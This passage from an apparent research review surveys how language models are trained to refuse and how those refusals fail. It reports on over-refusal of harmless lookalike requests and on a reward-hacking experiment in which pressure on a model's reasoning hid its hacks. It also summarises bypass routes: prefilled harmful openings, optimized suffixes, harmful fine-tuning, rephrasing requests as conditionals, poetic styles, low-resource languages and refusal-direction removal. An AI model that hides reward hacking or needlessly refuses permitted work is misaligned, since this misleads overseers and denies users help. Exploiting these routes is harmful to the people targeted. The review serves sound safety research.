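1. A reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant safety policy and an instruction to consult the policy before answering.
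2. It writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model that has the policy filters out unsafe answers.
3. Developers fine-tune the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, but leave out the policy, so the model learns to recall and apply the policy itself.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for refusing or complying correctly.

A model trained on reasons judges the request before refusing, but its refusal can still be a stock phrase. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, o3 identified the danger in a request about pyrotechnics, cited its policy, and then wrote only "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

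The reasoning could also depend on surface wording. When another request asked for the same information in more neutral technical language, o3 treated it as an engineering calculation and answered in full. One pair of requests can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that reasoning about a policy doesn't guarantee that a model will decide whether to refuse based on the request's meaning.

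Yuan and colleagues blame training that concentrates on the user's apparent intent. Their alternative, safe completions, judges the answer instead. In the fine-tuning stage, the model learns to choose between answering directly, giving only general information that is safe, and declining with a brief reason and alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

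r = h × s

An invented example shows what this does to a stock refusal when a request has both harmful and legitimate uses:

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Some usable dangerous detail | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| General explanation without dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| One-sentence stock refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

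The stock sentence earns little reward here because the helpfulness score covers clear reasons and relevant alternatives. It could earn full reward if the training only checked for a correct refusal. The graded safety score may also give later tokens more training signal, by Young's reasoning.

OpenAI compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in safety training: one was trained to refuse and the other was trained on safe completions. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear, slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, and about equally safe otherwise. Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal version. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons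 and the refusal version's in 30%.

Its failures were also milder. The reviewers rated a third fewer of its answers clearly unsafe. The gains were larger between o3 and GPT-5, which OpenAI trained on safe completions, but those models differ in many other ways.

Some of the reported improvement in helpfulness comes from how responses were scored. OpenAI's automatic grader gave bare refusals the lowest score by definition, so a model that adds relevant alternatives will score higher even if it refuses the same requests. The human comparisons don't have that problem. Neither evaluation measured how varied the wording was or systematically reworded requests, so neither shows how far the new behavior depends on surface cues.

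The user's intent still matters under this approach, since OpenAI's policy is that the model should decline if the user states a clear intention to cause harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed. Offers of help, already common in the newer refusals that Li and colleagues coded, can also become formulaic.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out the principles behind the model's training, mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways rather than listing unexplained rules. Such explanations could help a model handle cases that no rule mentions. To measure their effect on refusals, researchers would need to train matched models on the same principles with and without the reasons, much as Kim and Kim did with example answers.

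### When training changes only the stated reasons

A model trained on reasons may learn to write acceptable ones without changing the behavior they are supposed to explain, a risk that training on a set phrase does not carry. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example involving reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the relevant figures.

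A small training run, not part of any production model, put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

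The example concerns shortcuts on tasks, not refusals, but a reward for well-explained refusals could have a similar effect. OpenAI's safe-completion reward avoids the most direct form of the problem because it scores only the final answer, not the private reasoning, during reinforcement learning. But it still rewards the reasons given in that answer. A model could raise its score by learning which explanations graders rate highly, even if those explanations don't determine whether it refuses.

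## Training models to refuse after a bad start

If tuned models continue harmful answers because their training never included partly written ones, then training on such cases should teach them to stop. Qi and colleagues tested this in 2024 with "safety recovery examples", each consisting of a harmful request, the first part of a harmful answer, and an abrupt switch to a refusal such as "I cannot fulfill your request". Ordinary safety data does not include such text because people who write example answers are unlikely to write it and tuned models rarely produce it.

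Qi and colleagues made 256 of these examples and mixed them with ordinary instructions, using the original model's own answers to keep its everyday behavior the same. Training minimized

0.2 × [−log p(refusal | request, first k tokens of harmful answer)] + 0.8 × [−log p(usual answer | ordinary request)]

Half the time k was 0, so the example was an ordinary refusal with no harmful tokens before it. Otherwise k was a random number from 1 to 100. The harmful tokens serve only as context, so the model does not learn to write them. Qi and colleagues could not retrain Llama 2 from scratch because Meta has not published its safety data, so they trained the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat further.

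The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully. An optimized suffix is text that a program adds to a request to make compliance more likely.

| Test | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Optimized suffix, main benchmark | 36.5 | 18.4 |
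| Optimized suffix, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |

The gains are largest on the test that most resembles the training. Suffixes still worked on almost a fifth of requests, but that figure averages the three most successful of ten attempts, so it is close to a worst case. The model remained about as useful on ordinary instructions. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The fine-tuned model's divergence from the base model rose at later positions in harmful answers.

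The recovery examples gave the model extra refusals as well as harmful starts, but later comparisons make it unlikely that the refusals alone helped. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, a Llama 2 model trained on the same requests with ordinary refusals still gave harmful answers 75.3% of the time after 25 harmful tokens, compared with 3.8% for a model trained on refusals that followed harmful starts. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison in four models. In Llama 3 8B, the rate of harmful answers after a harmful start was 82.7% with ordinary refusal training and 3.0% with harmful starts added. These models could evidently learn to stop partway through a harmful answer, but ordinary refusal training had not taught them to.

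### Protecting the opening during fine-tuning

Recovery training protects a model much less against fine-tuning on harmful data. Qi and colleagues also tried the reverse approach, constrained fine-tuning, which keeps the model's predictions for the first five tokens of a response close to the original model's without constraining later tokens.

Let r be the ratio of the new model's probability for a training token to the original model's. The loss for each token is

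−(2 ÷ β) × ln σ(β × ln r), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The effect is easier to see in the gradient, which equals the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by

w = 2 ÷ (1 + r^β)

At the start of fine-tuning, r is 1, so w is 1 and the model learns normally. As a token becomes more likely than it was before fine-tuning, w shrinks, and it shrinks faster when β is larger. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token is ten times as likely as before, w is 0.02 if β is 2 but 0.89 if β is 0.1. The model can therefore learn new content but can hardly change how it begins its responses.

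The table compares the two approaches in Llama 2, again by the percentage of harmful requests answered harmfully. The middle column shows the recovery-trained model after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Recovery-trained first | Constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 55.2 | 4.6 |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5 | 53.9 | 8.1 |
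| Harmful answers tied to a hidden trigger | 90.9 | 80.0 | 10.9 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

The constraint worked about as well in Gemma, where harmful examples raised the rate to 81.6% without it and 1.9% with it. It seldom reduced task performance much, although Llama 2 reached 37.4% accuracy in mathematics with it, compared with 41.7% without it. Emphasizing the first five tokens was essential. With the weak setting at every position, harmful examples still raised the rate to 86.2%. The strong setting at every position kept the rate at 0.5% but left accuracy in mathematics at only 2.1%.

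Part of the benefit comes from warm-up. Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, because the constraint has no effect until the model has begun to change. Without warm-up, the attack success rate after training on harmful examples was 29.1% instead of 4.6%. On the dialogue summaries, warm-up alone cut the attack success rate from 23.4% to 3.8%, while the constraint alone left it at 23.1%. So the constraint matters most when the data is harmful, and warm-up may be enough for harmless data.

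Qi and colleagues suggest that harmless fine-tuning erodes safety by changing how responses begin. Tuned models assign very high probability to stock openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the examples in a summarizing data set begin directly with the summary. Learning to skip the stock opening requires large changes at the first few positions, which may also disrupt the refusal openings. This explanation is consistent with the timing of the damage from the summaries, most of which occurred in the first 10 of more than 600 training steps.

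Constrained fine-tuning can protect a model only when its developer controls the fine-tuning, as with a paid service. It also preserves the stock refusal opening without teaching the model to refuse when that opening is replaced. Harmful data can still change the model's predictions for later tokens, so the model might still give a harmful answer if its response starts differently.

A more recent defense for models that write code has a similar aim. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that, in five models, harmful fine-tuning cut the probability of a refusal opening from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07, and the defense raised it to 0.34–0.77. The estimate relies on a list of 22 refusal phrases, so it measures how well the defense restores familiar openings.

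### Later methods

Since 2025, researchers have extended recovery training in several ways. Xie and colleagues train a model to refuse even when its refusal mechanism is damaged. They first find a refusal direction, the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then remove this direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions while the model trains on refusals. Their training data also includes refusals that begin after 20 to 25 harmful tokens.

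*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* instead tries to complete the model's safety training. In harmful contexts, it penalizes the 100 tokens that the base model most favors compared with the tuned model. The model also learns to imitate a teacher that slightly exaggerates the differences between the base and tuned models.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* trains models to recover from harmful text anywhere in an answer, including the middle of a refusal. For each example, the researchers consider 32 places where a harmful passage could interrupt the refusal. They choose the place where the model is most likely to continue the harmful passage rather than refuse again, and train the model to return to the refusal from there.

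*ShallowDefend* accepts that early tokens control the rest of the output and makes better use of them by having models write an assessment of the user's intent and a decision before each reply. The attacks it targets spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking turns, so reinforcement learning rewards the right decision at the end of a conversation.

| Training | Model and test | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | False refusals |
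|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of the refusal direction, plus harmful starts | Llama 3 8B, harmful start | 86.8% | 0.4% | 28.5% after training |
| Completed learning of late positions | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful start | 90.1% | 14.8% | Not in main results |
| Recovery from harmful text anywhere | Llama 2 7B, 25 harmful tokens within a refusal | 76.6% | 2.7% | Not in main results |
| Assessment and decision before the reply | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful conversations | 40.1% | 9.6% | 10.0% before, 20.4% after |

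These tests differ too much to rank the methods. In the third row, the "before" figure is for a model that had extra training on ordinary refusals, and the last row does not involve displaced openings. *Rethinking Deep Alignment* compares its method directly with recovery examples in Llama 2, where the two performed almost equally, with 0.5% and 0.8% harmful answers after a bad start. The paper's results also vary across models, and Qwen2.5 7B still gave harmful answers 44.3% of the time after training, down from 85.9%.

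Some of the gains come with drawbacks besides false refusals. Xie and colleagues' method lowered Llama 3's conversation score from 6.89 to 5.94 on a ten-point scale, though ordinary refusal training had already lowered it to 6.27.

### More triggers or better judgment

A model could pass most of these tests by following a formula. In recovery examples, every harmful start leads to a refusal, so a model can fit the data by learning that "I cannot" follows harmful-looking text wherever that text appears. Young's proposed recovery penalty, which rewards words such as "Sorry" at every position, could teach the same formula. It would have more triggers than a formula that works only at the start of an answer, and it would make the model safer, but the model would not need to judge what the answer would enable someone to do.

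Testing a model on a kind of interruption absent from its training can help distinguish a rule tied to the start of an answer from a general ability to recognize harm. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* does this by placing harmful passages in the middle of refusals. Having already begun to refuse did not protect Llama 2 with ordinary refusal training. It gave harmful answers 76.6% of the time after a 25-token harmful passage within a refusal, and 75.3% after a passage of the same length at the start. Recovery training on harmful starts cut these rates to 18.4% and 3.8%. It therefore prevented about three-quarters of the failures on the unfamiliar interruption, though the paper describes this as poor transfer. A rule tied narrowly to the start would not have helped there, while a general ability to recognize harm should have helped more, unless the model recognized the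 harm but had not learned to act on it at that point.

Training on interruptions within refusals reduced the rate of harmful answers after such interruptions to 2.7%, but in Gemma 2 9B it seems to have weakened protection elsewhere. When a response began with 25 harmful tokens, this version gave harmful answers 13.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the version trained on harmful starts. If both versions were learning the same judgment of harm, where in a response they were trained to refuse should matter less. The paper gives no error ranges for Gemma, so the difference may be partly noise.

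Xie and colleagues' results also suggest that models learn separate protections. Llama 3 trained only on harmful starts gave harmful answers to 77.7% of requests when the researchers removed its refusal direction. When they instead trained it with the direction removed but without harmful starts, it almost always withstood the removal but failed 83.7% of the time after a harmful start. However, this second kind of training generalized to harmful requests written as programming tasks, which the researchers had kept out of training. The model failed on 5.2% of them, compared with 58.8% after ordinary refusal training. Mistral 7B did not generalize this way even with the full method, and failed on 73.5% of the programming tasks.

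#### Reasons after a recovery

A model that understands why it is stopping should be able to give a reason that fits the request. *Rethinking Deep Alignment* comes closest to measuring whether a model can do this. It tested Qwen3 8B on 384 harmful requests, each with the start of a harmful answer already supplied, and recorded whether each answer was safe and whether it included reasoning about safety.

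| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, with reasoning | 9 | 196 |
| Safe, without reasoning | 6 | 125 |
| Harmful, with reasoning | 136 | 35 |
| Harmful, without reasoning | 233 | 28 |

The paper emphasizes that safe answers with reasoning increased 22-fold, and interprets this as a sign that the model now deliberates to prevent harm. But safe answers without reasoning also increased 21-fold. Reasoning appeared in 60% of safe answers before training and 61% after, so a safe answer was about as likely to include reasoning as before. Before training, the model also reasoned about safety in 136 answers that were still harmful. Counting the answers that give reasons doesn't show whether those reasons led to the refusals, and the paper does not report whether the reasons fitted each request.

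Methods that let a model retract what it has written could provide a better test. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), the model can write a reset token after an unsafe partial answer and start again. The user doesn't see the abandoned text. The token is formulaic, but the answer that follows need not be. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) lets the model return to any earlier point and replace only the unsafe passage, which requires it to locate the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model outputs the type of violation and then how far to go back. Researchers could check both against human labels, including on unfamiliar kinds of harm. A model that only reacts to alarming words should often give the wrong type or go back to the wrong place.

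#### Harmless lookalikes

The rate of false refusals shows whether a model has become more discerning or only more cautious. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 with ordinary refusal training refused 39.5% of 200 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The rate was only 20.0% when the training included recovery examples, in which a refusal follows a harmful start. This may be because refusals in recovery examples depend partly on text in the answer, which weakens their link to alarming words in the request. Both versions had also trained on 500 other harmless requests of this kind from the same two benchmarks, so they may refuse less familiar ones more often.

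Removing the refusal direction during training raised false refusals again. The rate was 49.5% when the researchers always removed the direction and 28.5% at their chosen setting, in which they selected each layer with probability 0.5 and then each token position within the selected layers with the same probability. Past a certain point, the extra robustness seems to come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds.

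*ShallowDefend* reports a larger increase in false refusals. In Qwen3 8B, the average share of safe answers in harmful conversations rose from 46.1% to 93.4%, but false refusals rose from 7.2% to 26.4% on XSTest and from 15.6% to 56.8% on XSB, another test with harmless requests. The 41-point increase on XSB was nearly as large as the 47-point gain in safety. A second version, which could also redirect the user safely and used a judge model's verdicts as its reward, had fewer false refusals but was less safe.

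However, *ShallowDefend* also has the best evidence that training can affect more than a trigger. It replaced the model's assessment with a fixed one that ended in a decision to either refuse or comply. The 104 test conversations came from an attack family used in training but had unfamiliar harmful goals. A forced decision to refuse made even untrained models reply safely every time, much as a refusal opening does for a base model. After a forced decision to comply, the untrained models mostly gave harmful replies, but the trained ones remained far safer. The trained models had apparently learned to avoid harm in their replies even when the preceding decision was wrong. But when harmful text followed a forced refusal, the trained Llama model gradually lost its safety, and the trained Qwen3 model soon did little better than the untrained one.

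The two lines before the reply also seem to have different functions. Removing the decision line from Llama's training reduced safety on every test, and on attacks written by people, the model became less safe than the original. Removing the assessment line reduced safety much less but increased false refusals. So the assessment apparently helps the model choose which requests to refuse, while the decision makes the reply follow that choice. This division resembles compositional behavior, in which a judgment and a stance are separate parts, even though the decision is always one of a few stock labels.

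All these tests put the alarming words in the request. None of the studies appears to have tested what happens when such words occur partway through a harmless answer, such as "kill" in instructions for stopping a computer program. A model that refuses whenever harmful-looking text appears would stop partway, while one that responds to the meaning of the whole answer would finish it. Recovery examples do little to teach this distinction, because the ordinary answers mixed in with them seldom contain such words.

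*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) trains models by starting their reasoning badly, with unsafe reasoning on harmful requests and overcautious reasoning on harmless ones, and rewarding them for overriding it. A model that always switched to refusing would lose the reward on harmless requests. Researchers could test models trained in other ways by beginning the answer to a harmless question with "I'm sorry, but I can't" and checking whether the model reverses the refusal and helps.

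## Whether refusal follows the meaning or the form of a request

Kim and Kim kept the harmful requests the same and changed the refusals. Researchers can instead change the requests to test whether a model still refuses when they reword a harmful request, and whether it helps when they remove the harm but keep most of the words.

Both tests can mislead. Rewording can change what a request asks for, and a model is more likely to comply at least once if it is given a request many times. A new form can also raise or lower a model's refusal rate for all requests without affecting how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. To check for this, a tester needs the refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests in every form.

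### Commands, questions and conditionals

Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion found that models often answer harmful requests phrased as questions about the past. That rewording both turns a command into a question and changes the tense. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) separated the two changes. They took 100 harmful commands and 100 harmless ones that resemble them, and had a Llama model rewrite each in seven other forms: four kinds of question, a statement, a conditional, and a nominalized version that replaces verbs with abstract nouns. Turning commands into questions made attacks more successful, and the past tense added to the effect.

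The study tested 16 tuned models with up to 70 billion parameters, sampled ten answers to each request, and counted an attack as successful if any of the ten was harmful. Requests phrased as conditionals had the highest success rate in every model. Their success rate exceeded that of commands by between 15 percentage points (Tulu 3 70B) and 71 points (Apertus 8B). In three model families, this gap was larger in the larger model.

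Trying each request ten times makes a weakness look bigger, because a model that complied 5% of the time on each independent try would comply at least once for 40% of requests. In Gemma 2 2B, the gap between commands and conditionals was 60 points over ten tries but 24 points when the model gave only its most probable answer. The table shows how many of the 100 requests of each kind Gemma refused in the single-answer test.

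| Form of request | Harmful, refused | Harmless, refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Statement | 98 | 30 | 68 |
| Passive question | 90 | 8 | 82 |
| Present-tense question | 89 | 16 | 73 |
| Future-tense question | 88 | 16 | 72 |
| Past-tense question | 83 | 17 | 66 |
| Nominalized | 79 | 13 | 66 |
| Conditional | 76 | 8 | 68 |

Even this small model refused 86% of the reworded harmful requests. The last column also changes much less than the form effect alone would suggest, because conditionals lowered refusals of both harmful requests (by 24 points) and harmless ones (by 17). So the form of a request seems to affect mainly how readily this model refuses anything alarming, and less whether it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

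Klerings and colleagues also looked for the cue inside Gemma and found a feature of its activations that responds to imperative verbs. When they amplified this feature, the model refused all 97 reworded harmful requests that it had previously answered. When they amplified random features instead, it refused 18% of them. But amplifying the imperative feature also made the model refuse about half of the harmless lookalikes it had previously answered. When they suppressed the feature, the model gave harmful answers to only 8% of harmful commands.

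They conclude that the imperative form is necessary but not sufficient for refusal. Calling it necessary is too strong, since Gemma refused most requests in every other form. The evidence does support the claim that it is not sufficient, because three other models given 60 everyday commands refused at most 1% of the time. Refusal in these models apparently depends on both a judgment of harm and the grammatical form of the request, though a strong enough judgment of harm can produce refusal without the imperative form.

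### Training on more varied syntax

Klerings and colleagues suspected that the training data contributed to the weakness, because commands far outnumber questions in the tuning data of three open model families. Commands make up 81–87% of the prompts in Olmo 3's data, depending on the stage of training, and 59–82% in the other two. In Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, however, the safety examples were more balanced between commands and questions than the rest of the data, and both still had the weakness, so a shortage of harmful questions can't fully explain it in those models.

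A training experiment provides better evidence. Klerings and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on the same ordinary data. They added no safety examples for the first copy, harmful commands paired with refusals for the second, and the same kind of examples with the requests paraphrased in various ways for the third. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded at least once in ten tries.

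| Form of request | No safety examples | Commands only | Varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Present-tense question | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Future-tense question | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Passive question | 76 | 49 | 13 |
| Nominalized | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Past-tense question | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |

Refusal training on commands alone carried over partly to questions and hardly at all to conditionals. Training on varied forms removed most of the difference between forms without reducing general ability. Klerings and colleagues report that it cut the worst case from 85% to 8%, but both figures are for conditionals. After varied training, the worst form was the plain command, at 23%. They suggest this happened because the model had seen fewer harmful commands, while the ordinary data still taught it to obey commands. They give no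 false refusal rates for these three models, so some of the gain may come from extra caution. However, a model that had only become more cautious should not have done worse on commands.

Training a model to recover from a harmful opening, as Qi and colleagues did, does little to make refusal less dependent on a request's form. In Gemma 2 9B, it reduced the largest gap between commands and another form from 25 points to 19. A model can therefore learn to refuse later in its answer while its refusals still depend on how the user phrased the request.

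### Grammatical templates in requests

In principle, a model could learn to recognize a kind of task from grammar alone. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested this by applying part-of-speech templates to requests instead of outputs. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on facts, giving each type of fact its own sentence template. The 13-billion-parameter model then completed 93% of facts correctly both when words were replaced with synonyms and when antonyms changed the sentence's meaning. When the template came from a different subject area, accuracy fell by 51 percentage points with synonyms and 37 with antonyms. The model had evidently learned to infer the subject area from grammar.

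Their evidence on refusal is less clear. The tuned OLMo 2 7B refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. The rate fell as low as 2.5% when the researchers added exact wording from its training data, taken from a set of reasoning exercises that contains no refusals. With synonyms in the same grammatical pattern, the model still refused 36%. If grammar were the main cue, the synonyms should have lowered the rate nearly as much. Random words in the same pattern lowered the rate to 22% in one position and raised it to 55% in another. Random words in a pattern from mathematics exercises raised it to 45% and 51% in those positions, so the choice of pattern made a clear difference only in the first. Overall, wording based on mathematics exercises raised refusals more often than it lowered them, in one case to 79%.

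The experiment is stronger evidence that a familiar phrase can keep a model from refusing than that a grammatical pattern can. Adding part of an unrelated task also changes what the user seems to want, so the change is not only one of form.

### Requests for a particular style

Requests often specify a format, such as a list or a poem, that doesn't affect whether the topic is dangerous. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) collected 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and had GPT-4o reduce each to its core intent. They gave both versions to 36 tuned models, and in 32 of them the full requests drew harmful answers more often than the reduced ones. Mistral models showed the largest increases, while some Gemma and Llama models were safer with the full requests. Neither model size nor release date predicted the effect.

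However, some of the difference may arise because the shortened version is often a bare phrase, which a model can answer by discussing the topic harmlessly. That explanation fits less well with a smaller test, in which Xiao and colleagues added six styles to 50 harmful intents. Asking for a list raised the average success rate by only 1.5 points, while asking for a poem raised it by 10, a news story by 13 and Shakespearean English by 29. A list is as definite a task as a poem, so the particular style must matter too.

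Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned models on harmless instructions that all asked for the same style. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful requests succeeded much more often when they asked for the style used in training. Their proposed remedy, SafeStyle, adds just 50 refusals of harmful requests in the matching style to the training data. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, after training on 10,000 harmless instructions.

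| Style of training and test requests | No safety examples | Safety examples in mixed styles | Safety examples in matching style |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Matching the style of the safety examples matters most for poems and legal documents, where ordinary safety examples left a sizable increase. Qi and colleagues' constrained fine-tuning, which protects the opening words of a response, also kept the increase below one point in every style. But in five of the six styles, it improved the model's answers in that style less than SafeStyle did.

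After these models were trained on requests for lists, they complied more often with harmful requests for lists, even when the wording differed from the training data. Sharing only an opening verb with the training data had a much smaller effect. The models had learned that requests for lists are safe to answer, not just to respond to a fixed string of words. Asking for a list is part of a request's meaning, but it has nothing to do with whether the request is harmful.

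### Harmless content that provokes refusal

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful requests from a safety data set, removing the harm but keeping the harmless actions and general wording, such as "Can you help me". They call what remains a refusal trigger.

Researchers trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which had refused few harmful requests, on the original harmful requests paired with refusals and on ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. The model refused 4% of the triggers before this training and 71% afterward. Rewording the triggers without changing their content left the rate at 71%. Dropping one detail lowered it to 64%, and letting GPT-4o drop any number of details lowered it to 45%.

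These refusals depended on the subject matter and hardly at all on exact phrases. Kim and Kim's keyword experiment showed that a refusal statement can become linked to a single word, but here the link seems to be with a whole situation. A model that refuses a harmless request about opening an office filing cabinet, because its training included a burglary, has generalized beyond the wording without learning why the burglary example called for refusal.

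Xue and colleagues' remedy is to add the triggers to the training data, paired with helpful answers. They trained one model with 248 such examples and another with about 22,000 ordinary instructions. On a hard set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the model trained with triggers refused 59% and the model trained with ordinary instructions refused 99.9%. On SORRY-Bench, the model trained with triggers complied with 8% of harmful requests, compared with 1% for the other model. But the model trained with ordinary instructions also refused 96% of school mathematics problems, which suggests that something had gone wrong in its training. Two models trained by reinforcement learning give a fairer comparison, because neither refused any mathematics problems. In that comparison, the triggers lowered refusals on the hard set from 98% to 57%. All these rates are approximate, because Xue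 and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases.

### Rewording in larger models

Many of the models in these studies are small, but Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 on 370 harmful requests. They presented each request in its original form, as an English paraphrase, in Chinese, in a mixture of English and Chinese, and as an indirect or hypothetical question.

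Average refusal rates stayed between 75% and 82% across all five forms. Of 20 comparisons with the original wording, six showed a statistically significant change in the rate of unsafe answers, and in five of those the rewording lowered it. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave unsafe answers to 19% of the original requests and 7% of the indirect questions. Part of that drop probably comes from the rewording itself, since a judge model found that about 18% of the indirect questions had lost their harmful intent.

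Answers to individual requests were less stable than the averages. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of requests got a safe answer in their original form and an unsafe one in at least one other form. Two of the models produced no such changes when Zhou and colleagues repeated the original wording five times, so chance doesn't explain this. The same rewordings also made the models refuse 6% to 18% of 250 harmless requests they had answered before.

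Translating the requests into Chinese lowered refusal rates by 2 to 13 percentage points. If these models relied on particular alarming English words, translation should have eliminated most of their refusals. The results look more like a judgment that depends partly on wording, so borderline requests can be either refused or answered.

### Refusal across languages

Translating a request changes every word and keeps its meaning, but it also tests whether the model understands the language. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 88% of harmful requests in ten languages with plentiful online text, 79% in seven with less, and 44% in the six with the least, such as Khmer and Yoruba. They refused only about 10% of harmless requests in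 those six, so they still distinguished harmful from harmless requests to some extent. *LSR* (2026) reports a similar drop, from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages.

A model might answer these requests because it doesn't recognize the harm, or because it recognizes the harm and doesn't act on it. Aziz and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. They took the difference between the models' average activations on harmful and harmless requests in the ten well-resourced languages, and used it to score requests in the others. In most languages, a harmful request had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one. But harmful requests scored lower overall in the languages with the least text. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal, many refusals returned.

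*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reported that removing a refusal direction found in one language disables refusal in others. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that this depends on the language the direction comes from. Qwen2.5 14B complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Removing the direction found in English or Belarusian disabled refusal in other languages, but removing the one found in Bashkir left compliance in English at 6%. Adding the English direction reduced compliance only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The model may be weak both at recognizing harmful requests in these languages and at refusing the ones it recognizes.

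A list of English trigger words can't explain why models refuse reliably in German or Japanese, unless their developers included refusals in those languages in the training data. Most developers don't disclose enough about their training data to check whether they did.

Newer models differ in whether they comply with harmful requests more or less often when the language is not English. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, gave 14 models direct harmful requests in English and Korean, and the models complied with about 10% overall. Five closed models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, complied 4.5 points less often in Korean on average, while five open models complied 6 points more often. Refusals of harmless requests also rose in Korean, roughly doubling in some cases, so the closed models' lower compliance does not necessarily reflect better judgment. *Improving Methodologies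 for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards tend to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though this varies with the type of harm.

### Narrow requests and formulaic refusals as causes

Refusal could come to depend on a request's form if the harmful requests in the safety data are too similar for a model to learn which of their shared features matter. This could also happen if the refusals are so similar that the model learns to give a stock phrase in response to whatever the requests have in common.

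Klerings et al. removed most of the weakness on unfamiliar sentence forms by paraphrasing only the requests in the training data. Xiao et al. and Xue et al. also improved their models by changing which requests the training data contained. Too little variety in the training requests can therefore cause these failures, and a model can overcome them without more varied refusals.

Kim and Kim changed only the refusals. Removing the stock phrase greatly reduced false refusals but hardly affected compliance with disguised harmful requests. So far, the evidence links formulaic refusals mainly to false refusals, and narrow requests to both false refusals and compliance with harmful requests.

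No one seems to have varied both the range of requests and the type of refusal in the same experiment. Researchers could train four copies of a model, one on each combination of narrow or varied requests with stock or specific refusals, and test each copy on reworded harmful requests and on harmless requests that look similar. If the model ties the stock phrase to whatever the training requests share, removing that phrase should help most when the requests are narrow.

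## What a model's internal states show about refusal

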